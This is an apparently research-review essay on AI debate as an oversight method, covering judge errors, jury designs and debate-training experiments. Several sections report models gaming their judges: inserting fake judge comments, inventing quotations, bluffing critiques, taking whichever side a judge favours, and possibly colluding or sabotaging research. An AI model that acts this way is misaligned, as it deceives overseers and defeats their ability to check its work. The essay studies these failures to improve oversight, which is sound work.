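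Only 30 percent of judges noticed which side was using a manipulative style. Those who did chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the rest. Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who didn't. A checklist that directs judges to such evidence might help, although the people who looked for it unprompted may just have been better judges.

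The amount of text may matter more to persuasion than its style. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, at changing people's views on British policy. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more, but they also wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. An AI limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

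Those conversations had only one persuader and no correct answer, so they can't show whether an opponent would have restored the balance. They do support the short word limits in most debate experiments, because two AI debaters may be equally matched and still both write far more than a person can check.

### Errors that cancel and errors that debaters can exploit

How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose Alice's argument has one false step, about whether the furnace's valve is genuine. Bob finds it, and the judge has to decide whether Bob is right.

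If the judge is careless and has a 10 percent chance of getting any question wrong, Alice wins 10 percent of the time wherever she puts her false step, so Bob's guarantee falls from 1 to 0.9. The organisers can recover most of the lost 0.1 by asking several people the same question, provided their mistakes are independent.

Suppose the judge is right about everything except valves, and believes that any valve with a certificate is genuine. If one in a thousand of the questions the judge might face is about valves, the judge would score 99.9 percent on a random test. But Alice can lie about a certified valve and tell the truth about everything else. Even though Bob correctly directs the judge to the lie, the judge rules for Alice every time, so Bob's guarantee falls to zero.

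Judge hacking means winning a verdict by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right. The risk depends on the judge's accuracy on the worst question that a debater can reach, so average accuracy is a poor measure of it.

Some systematic errors are easy to measure. Elasky and colleagues found that in 14 of 20 sets of results, at least 70 percent of the judge's mistakes were approvals of wrong answers. Such a judge favours the debater who proposes an answer, and organisers who know this can ask that debater for stronger evidence. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, instructs a judge of mathematical solutions to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that cites an advanced result without proving it.

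Errors are harder to handle when nobody has noticed them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a rule for judges who are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim, and Bob may overrule the judge's answers as he likes on up to a share ε of questions.

With ε at 0.001, Bob could overrule the judge on every question about valves. Alice would then lose if her argument depended on the valve alone, even if the valve was genuine. If the debaters have unlimited computation, Alice can win exactly when her argument would still hold despite any set of errors of that size. Like the stability condition, the rule protects the judge by rejecting some true claims.

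Bob's list of exceptions could be too long to write down. UK AISI suggests that the organisers instead question a saved copy of Bob, as in cross-examination. For each question, the copy would decide whether to overrule the judge. The organisers would also test the copy on sample questions to make sure it didn't overrule the judge too often.

The share ε is also undefined until someone specifies the set of questions. A judge may be wrong about one in a thousand of the questions people normally ask, but debaters trained to win might ask almost only the unusual questions that the judge gets wrong. UK AISI points out that organisers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but the organisers would still have to assume that the judge answers most of those correctly.

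A reader of the post objected that the questions relevant to any one dispute are a tiny share of all possible questions, so Bob might be able to overrule every answer that could help Alice. UK AISI suggests estimating ε by having larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions. Another suggestion is to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then reduce it a little. This would base the level of protection on what the task allows rather than on how often judges are wrong.

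### Would a jury help?

A jury is the traditional remedy for one person's mistakes. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, by Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, describes the Condorcet jury theorem, under which adding judges makes the group more accurate if they make independent errors and each is right at least half the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the group less accurate.

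| Number of independent judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A jury therefore corrects only the errors that a minority of its members make. If most people wrongly believe that certified valves are genuine, a jury of 101 is more likely than a single judge to be wrong about them. Alice benefits because she can look for questions that most people get wrong.

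In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata called for solutions to this problem. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and his co-authors show that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and they argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. They also predict that enlarging a jury will not remove biases that its members share. They leave open whether jurors should deliberate, how to use jurors' confidence, and whether to mix people with AI systems.

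In Carro and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote among people was right 62.5 percent of the time after debate, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues present these as the best results of any method they tried. But they calculated both votes from individual verdicts that were right 61.3 percent of the time, so the simple vote added about 1 point and the weighted vote about 4. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 67 percent of the time. Discussion did not improve accuracy, as 63.0 percent of verdicts were right before it and 62.2 percent after. People who deliberated with two AI systems improved from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, but the change was not significant.

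For model juries, Carro and colleagues instructed some jurors to hold a true belief and others a false one. In half of the juries, the misinformed jurors outnumbered the others by one. When all the jurors were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the majority vote was right 53.8 percent of the time with three jurors and 56.3 percent with seven. This fits the prediction about shared biases, but the design made poor results likely, because the vote would have been right exactly half the time if every juror had kept its assigned belief.

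In juries of three copies of the same model, jurors in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for jurors in the majority. When the jury had to agree, these rates were 53.8 and 5.1 percent, and group accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Jurors deferred to the majority more than to the evidence. In these juries, minority jurors with the true belief gave way more often than those with the false one.

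Juries that mixed models from several companies did better than juries made up of copies of one model. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in mixed juries of seven, but lowered it from 50.9 to 48.1 percent in juries of copies. The mixed juries were also told to imitate people of different backgrounds, so either kind of variety could explain the improvement. Carro and colleagues did not test mixed juries that vote without discussion, the arrangement the theory would favour.

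Different models can still make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every jury of three drawn from five small language models. The best jury was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes. Three independent judges that were each right 89 percent of the time would together be right about 97 percent of the time.

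*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) used seven judges from seven companies, who voted on 600 candidate answers without seeing one another's votes. The majority was right 65.3 percent of the time when the vote was four to three, and 85.5 percent otherwise. A close vote is therefore a sign that an answer needs more checking. A single round of discussion removed much of the disagreement among the judges. But close votes account for only about 34 of the majority's 107 errors. In the other 73, at least five of the seven judges were wrong, so changing one vote would not have corrected the majority.

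Carro and colleagues assigned the statements their debaters defended, so these results describe a jury's average performance. A debater free to choose its own claims would need only one that most of the jury gets wrong.

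## Does zero-sum training produce opposed debaters and equilibrium play?

The seller and the rival had opposite interests before they met the customer, but debaters have opposite interests only if training rewards each one for verdicts that reduce the other's reward. The closest case in economics is therefore a decision maker who creates advocates by choosing how to pay them.

### Paying people to take sides

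*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organisation might hire two people to argue opposite sides of a question even though one person could investigate both. Suppose a customer has a standing order for a furnace that may have a hidden advantage, a hidden defect, both or neither. Proof of only the advantage is a reason to enlarge the order, and proof of only the defect is a reason to cancel it. If there is proof of both or neither, the customer should leave the order as it is.

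Looking for either fact takes an investigator $100 worth of effort and has a 30 percent chance of producing proof. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy* that decisions are easier to verify than information, so the customer has to base pay on the decision.

If the customer hires one investigator and pays whenever the order changes, an investigator who searches for one fact earns the payment 30 percent of the time. One who searches for both earns it 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 percent of the time, because two findings cancel out and leave the order unchanged. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the payment must be at least $833 to make it worthwhile. The customer then pays $350 on average for $200 worth of work. If each search succeeded half the time or more, the second would not raise the chance of payment, and no payment of this kind would get the investigator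 to do both searches.

Now suppose the customer hires two investigators and pays one only if the order grows and the other only if the customer cancels it. An investigator who searches gets paid 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 percent of the time, so a payment of $476 is enough to cover the cost of the search. The customer pays $200 on average, which is what the work costs.

Dewatripont and Tirole show that paying by the verdict can get people to put effort into investigating both sides of a question, and that two advocates may do this more cheaply than one neutral investigator. The same reasoning suggests why a consultant rewarded for the judge's approval has little reason to look for flaws in its own answer. But their model assumes that nobody can forge or conceal evidence and that the customer responds to it correctly, so it does not show that paying by the verdict makes anyone honest.

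Beniers and colleagues add a complication about timing. If one investigator proves the advantage early, the other can no longer get the order cancelled. The other can at best keep the order unchanged, which pays nothing under the original contract, so that investigator stops looking for defects. The customer can avoid this by hiring the investigators one after the other and setting the second one's pay after seeing what the first has found. In this example, paying $333 for keeping the order unchanged would be enough. Debates in which a critic responds to a finished proposal are sequential in the same way, since the critic knows what it has to defeat before it starts.

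### Why a reward is not yet an aim

The investigators respond to payment because they already want money. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number. The model produces several responses, and a program adjusts the model to make the ones with higher rewards more likely in future. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) emphasises that nobody knows exactly what preferences this leaves a model with. In the paper's theory, an AI agent acts on the sum of its reward and a payoff that the designer can't see.

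Suppose Alice has written faulty code and Bob knows where the fault is. Winning the debate is worth 1 to Bob, and having the faulty code accepted is worth v to him for some other reason. If he can win by exposing the fault, he does so only if v is less than 1. Debaters who care only about winning can't gain by colluding, because any deal that helps one hurts the other. To collude, they must both want something else. If a model has such an aim, two copies of it are especially likely to share it.

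A debater with a goal besides winning can sometimes pursue it without giving up the win. Several different arguments may win, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that the debater can choose among them based on its other goal.

Bergemann and colleagues note that rewards for AI agents, unlike wages, can be free and unlimited, which suggests that a designer could offer rewards large enough to outweigh v. That works in a model where the agent adds up its payoffs, but it may not work in training. For example, the algorithm used in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) divides the rewards for each group of responses by their spread, so multiplying every reward by 100 would change nothing.

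Another approach is to make each agent's reward depend on what the other does. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' applications, two agents each choose a number. The designer wants both numbers to match the truth, θ, but agent i prefers a number that differs from θ by a bias, bᵢ. If the designer knows how the two biases are related, but not how large they are, suitably linked rewards can bring both numbers very close to θ.

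A simplified case shows how. Suppose the truth is 50, and the designer knows that the agents have equal and opposite biases. Left alone, one with a bias of 4 says 54 and the other says 46. The designer now charges each of them c times the square of the difference between their answers, so agent i's payoff becomes

−(aᵢ − θ − bᵢ)² − c(a₁ − a₂)².

If each agent gives its best response to the other, the difference between their answers shrinks to |b₁ − b₂|/(1 + 2c). When c is 3.5, they answer 50.5 and 49.5, and when c is 39.5, they answer 50.05 and 49.95. Neither agent has become less biased, but their opposite biases offset each other.

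If both agents had a bias of 4, both would say 54 and the charge would never apply. The designer therefore needs to know something about how the biases are related before choosing the rewards. Debate also links the two rewards, but through the judge's verdict, and it assumes that any private payoffs the debaters have are small enough to ignore.

### Which side models choose to defend

In the original debate game, debaters choose their own answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, examined how four models make that choice, using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They treated a model's usual answer as its belief if rewording the question didn't change it, which left 145 of the original 300 questions. They then described a judge whose personality conflicted with that belief and asked the model which side it wanted to defend.

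All four models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but they rarely switched when the researchers left out the description of the judge. None of the models had trained for debate in this experiment, but training on verdicts would reinforce the habit, since agreeing with the judge is often the easiest way to win.

The models won more debates when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own views are another possible explanation. The judge, a smaller model instructed to be objective, tended to reach the same verdict on a question regardless of which models debated it. When both sides spoke at once, its verdicts on the same question agreed about 85 percent of the time. It probably had views of its own, and models tend to share views, so a debater that argued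 for its own belief may often have been arguing for the judge's. A different model, which compared single arguments without seeing the debates, rated the ones that went against the writer's beliefs as clearer and more relevant, so insincere arguments were evidently not hard to write.

### Training one model to play both sides

In early work on debate, such as Anthropic (2023), researchers usually prompted one system to argue against itself. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that earlier attempts to train debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate, and was the first to show that training could. But its debaters had to defend assigned answers, half of them wrong, so the experiment could not test whether training leads a model to choose better answers.

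*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Google DeepMind, August 2026) tests this directly. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. The task was competition mathematics, where each final answer can be checked. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one run that served as an upper benchmark.

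Each debate went as follows:

1. Alice wrote a solution.
2. Bob read it and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge read both and decided whether Alice's final answer was right. It did this eight times.
4. Alice received the share of votes in her favour, r, and Bob received 1 − r. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she got 0.75 and he got 0.25.

A single model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both debating roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept fixed during training. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

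A single model can learn to oppose itself because the program assigns credit to one role at a time. It picks one turn in the debate, keeps everything before that turn fixed, and generates several versions of the turn. If it picks Bob's turn, it compares several critiques of the same solution and makes the ones that earned Bob more reward more likely. If the program instead added Alice's and Bob's rewards together, the total would always be 1 and there would be nothing to learn. The researchers warn that the roles may still interfere with each other's learning, because every adjustment to Bob also changes Alice.

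| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who reads only her solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the other two methods. The comparison pooled four debate runs and three runs without a critic, and the gain of 2.1 points is small. The reported 99.87 percent probability that debate was better is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

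The results after the peak matter more. Without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising while Alice's accuracy fell, but with Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without correct answers to compare against can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer than one that must be stopped at the right moment.

The judge also remained more reliable with Bob. The researchers measured reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if the judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. Suppose 75 of Alice's 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. If the judge later accepts 20 wrong ones instead of 10, Alice's average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.90 although she is no more accurate, and the MCC falls from 0.58 to 0.19. In the experiment, the MCC fell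 steadily without Bob and held up for much longer with him.

Part of this stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so after the same number of steps the single-player model had been optimised more against the judge. Slower training probably doesn't explain all of the stability, because accuracy under debate levelled off about 40 percent of the way through training and stayed there.

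The transcripts show that without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or from a critic. She did this in about 90 percent of solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, Alice did not develop the same habits, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

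Training also made Bob a real opponent. His usual instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often conceded early in training but rarely by the end. He behaved the same way when the researchers told him simply to argue against Alice. Some of his objections identified steps she had skipped. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real.

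Training with this reward also overcame a bad instruction. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, and one solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." By the end of training, she ignored the instruction and was about as accurate as usual. The result is encouraging, but the researchers call the test relatively mild, and an instruction is much easier to override than an aim a model acquired in earlier training.

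### When the critic wins by bluffing

The DeepMind experiment worked only after the researchers limited the critic, Bob, to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers now think that training with debate will lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake.

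In a concurrent experiment that the DeepMind paper discusses, Wells and colleagues also trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics, with the small Llama 3.1 8B as one of the judges. The proposer's answers improved more than they did without a critic, but the critic behaved worse than DeepMind's. It learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate. In longer debates, it would first agree that a solution seemed correct and then attack it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

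The proposer could improve while the verdicts got worse because training compares several solutions to the same problem, so the judge only needs to favour right answers over wrong ones by some margin. If the critic persuades the judge to reject 90 percent of right answers and 98 percent of wrong ones, right answers are still accepted 8 percentage points more often, and so earn more reward on average. The proposer keeps learning until that difference disappears. In the economic model the aim is a correct decision, but in debate training the verdict is mainly a means of producing better answers, which it can do even if it is often wrong.

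The DeepMind critic behaved better partly because its problems were harder, and about a quarter of Alice's answers were still wrong at her peak. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of their problems, so their critic usually faced a correct solution. A critic rewarded for rejection has no honest way to get its reward when the solution is correct, so training then mostly reinforces dishonest objections. The word limits and the stronger judge in the DeepMind study probably helped as well.

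Speaking last can't explain the difference, because the critic had the last word in both experiments. It may still be an advantage, since the judge in Carro and colleagues' debates strongly favoured whichever debater spoke second when the two took turns.

The two experiments also agree more than their conclusions suggest. When the DeepMind researchers weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to bluff. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed she had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capital letters. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy close to its level with the normal judge, although her rebuttals were just as emphatic. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference.

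Arcadia Alignment, a research group, asked whether the critic needs to improve at all. Its researchers did not adjust any model's weights. They generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, had a weaker model score every combination, and then selected the solutions and critiques that scored best for their authors. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance that it is the best of n random draws is

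(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With a pool of 50, making ten draws instead of one raises the chance of getting the top solution from 2 percent to about 18 percent. The researchers could vary n separately for each player, which let them apply more pressure to one without changing the other.

On programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this effect, but selecting the most damaging critiques worked no better than using ordinary ones, within the margin of error. A rebuttal round raised accuracy on programming and visual puzzles and lowered it on formal proofs. The main results cover only 28 questions, partly because a full set of debates about one question cost around $500.

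This seems to conflict with the DeepMind finding that a frozen critic did no better than having no critic, but selection and reinforcement learning put very different pressure on the proposer. Selection can only choose among solutions the model has already written. Reinforcement learning lets the proposer discover habits that fool a particular critic on thousands of questions, and a frozen critic can't adapt. The Arcadia researchers similarly suggest that a better critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary one. Their debaters also could not reason privately before speaking, so a critic would often raise several false objections before reaching a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to doubt the critic.

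### What a safety case would require

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl and colleagues, sets out what would have to be true before a company could rely on debate training. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The argument that such an agent is safe depends on four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
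2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent does not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The work can tolerate some errors.

An equilibrium theorem supports the first two claims only if training finds something close to the equilibrium, and only if the equilibrium rewards honesty.

### Has training found the best moves?

Training can reinforce only what a model tries. Suppose Bob would win by exposing a kind of flaw but hardly ever mentions it, either because the idea rarely occurs to him or because he and Alice share an aim that the flaw serves. If he mentions it once in 1,000 attempts, 80,000 attempts will produce about 80 examples, and each one that wins makes him more likely to mention it again. But if he mentions it only once in a billion attempts, training will almost certainly never see it, and he will stay silent however large the reward for speaking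 up. Buhl and colleagues therefore make their argument depend on guarantees that the agent explores enough.

A model can also settle on a strategy that no small change improves, even though a very different one would do better. Bob, the DeepMind critic, may be an example. Its reward stopped rising fairly early, so the researchers ran a separate test that used the correct answers to train it. It became good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth. The researchers could not tell whether the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too erratic to learn from.

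If one player becomes much stronger, the other may stop learning. When all eight votes go to Bob whatever Alice writes, every solution she writes earns zero, so training cannot favor one over another. This is another reason for the word limit, which kept Bob from winning every time. For the same reason, a developer may have to keep adjusting the rules as the players improve. The penalties for breaking these limits mean that the rewards do not always add up to 1, because a penalty is subtracted from one player's reward without being added to the other's.

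Even two well-matched players may never settle into equilibrium. Suppose Alice can hide an error in step 1 or step 2, and Bob has time to check only one of them. In equilibrium, both choose at random. In training, if Alice puts the error in step 1 slightly too often, Bob learns to check step 1, so Alice moves the error to step 2 and Bob follows. Under some learning rules, each player's average choice over time approaches the equilibrium even though their current choices keep cycling. But a developer normally deploys the final model, not an average of its earlier versions, so the deployed Bob might always check step 1.

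The DeepMind researchers looked for such cycles by having Alice play against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Both players improved at first, and after about 40 percent of training the results were fairly stable, with no clear cycling. This is good evidence that learning had slowed, but weaker evidence of equilibrium, because a strategy neither player has tried might still beat the current one. A stricter test would be to freeze Alice and train a new Bob for a long time to beat her.

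Matching the rewards to a theorem doesn't remove these difficulties. Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* used reinforcement learning to train models for prover-estimator debate on long reading tasks, and reports misaligned incentives even though the rewards were carefully fitted to the theory.

### Does good play mean honest play?

Suppose training does find the equilibrium. Let J(a, c) be the probability that the judge accepts Alice's answer a after hearing Bob's critique c. If Bob always finds the critique that hurts her most, Alice does best to choose the answer that maximises

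min_c J(a, c).

The correct answer does not appear in this formula and matters only through its effect on the judge. Take the judge from the earlier example, who trusts any certified valve, and suppose a sound safety report survives Bob's best attack 90 percent of the time. A report that relies on a fake valve with a certificate survives every time, so Alice will not be honest in any equilibrium. More training makes this outcome more likely, because a less thorough search might never find the valve.

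Single-player experiments show how much a model can exploit such weaknesses in a judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics with their own verdicts as the reward, and limited their written reasoning to keep accuracy low. The judge's approval rate rose from 72 to 94 percent while accuracy stayed near 20 percent. The mistakes became harder to spot. A panel of three models from different companies still approved 55 percent of the wrong answers, even though it accepted an answer only if all three agreed.

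Zhou also shows that a model's accuracy limits judge hacking. If a model is right with probability p, the judge's approval rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most 1 − p, the share of answers that are wrong. This limit was about 80 percentage points in Zhou's main experiment and would be about 27 for the DeepMind model at its single-player peak. The most difficult tasks, where people need the most help with oversight, therefore leave the most room for judge hacking.

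When the judge had to write its own answer before considering the candidate's, its approval of wrong answers fell from about 72 percent to 1 percent. This works very well on problems the judge can solve. On the harder problems that debate is meant for, the judge's own answer will often be wrong, and the judge will reject correct answers that differ from it.

Wang's experiments suggest that the quality of the judge matters more than how much weaker it is than the model it supervises. Across 12 pairings of small models, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end. The gap between judge and model had no clear effect, although 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. Nearly all the judges were larger than the models they judged, whereas debate is meant for judges that are weaker than the models they supervise.

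One of Wang's examples suggests why a critic can still help. A problem asked how many pictures three children drew altogether. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge in the main set of runs accepted it. If a critic had pointed to the addition, the judge could easily have checked it, so this mistake would probably be caught when both sides play well. The fake valve would still fool the judge, because the judge stays wrong even after Bob has pointed to it.

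### After training

Buhl and colleagues propose to keep the agent honest by continuing to train it while it works. This makes the DeepMind result on lasting accuracy especially relevant, because the developer cannot choose a stopping point if training continues indefinitely. Continued training also gives the agent more time to find the judge's weaknesses, and real research will present questions that the developer never used in training.

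In the DeepMind experiment, the researchers told Alice in her instructions that an opponent would look for any possible error in her solution. They did not report how she answers when she has no reason to expect an opponent, such as when users receive only her answer.

Whether the work can tolerate errors depends less on training than on how people use the answers. At her peak with Bob, Alice still gave a wrong final answer to about one problem in four. That may be acceptable for an agent that proposes experiments for others to repeat, but not for one whose single mistake could disable a safety system. Average accuracy also does not show whether the remaining errors are accidents or the few cases in which the agent had a reason to deceive.
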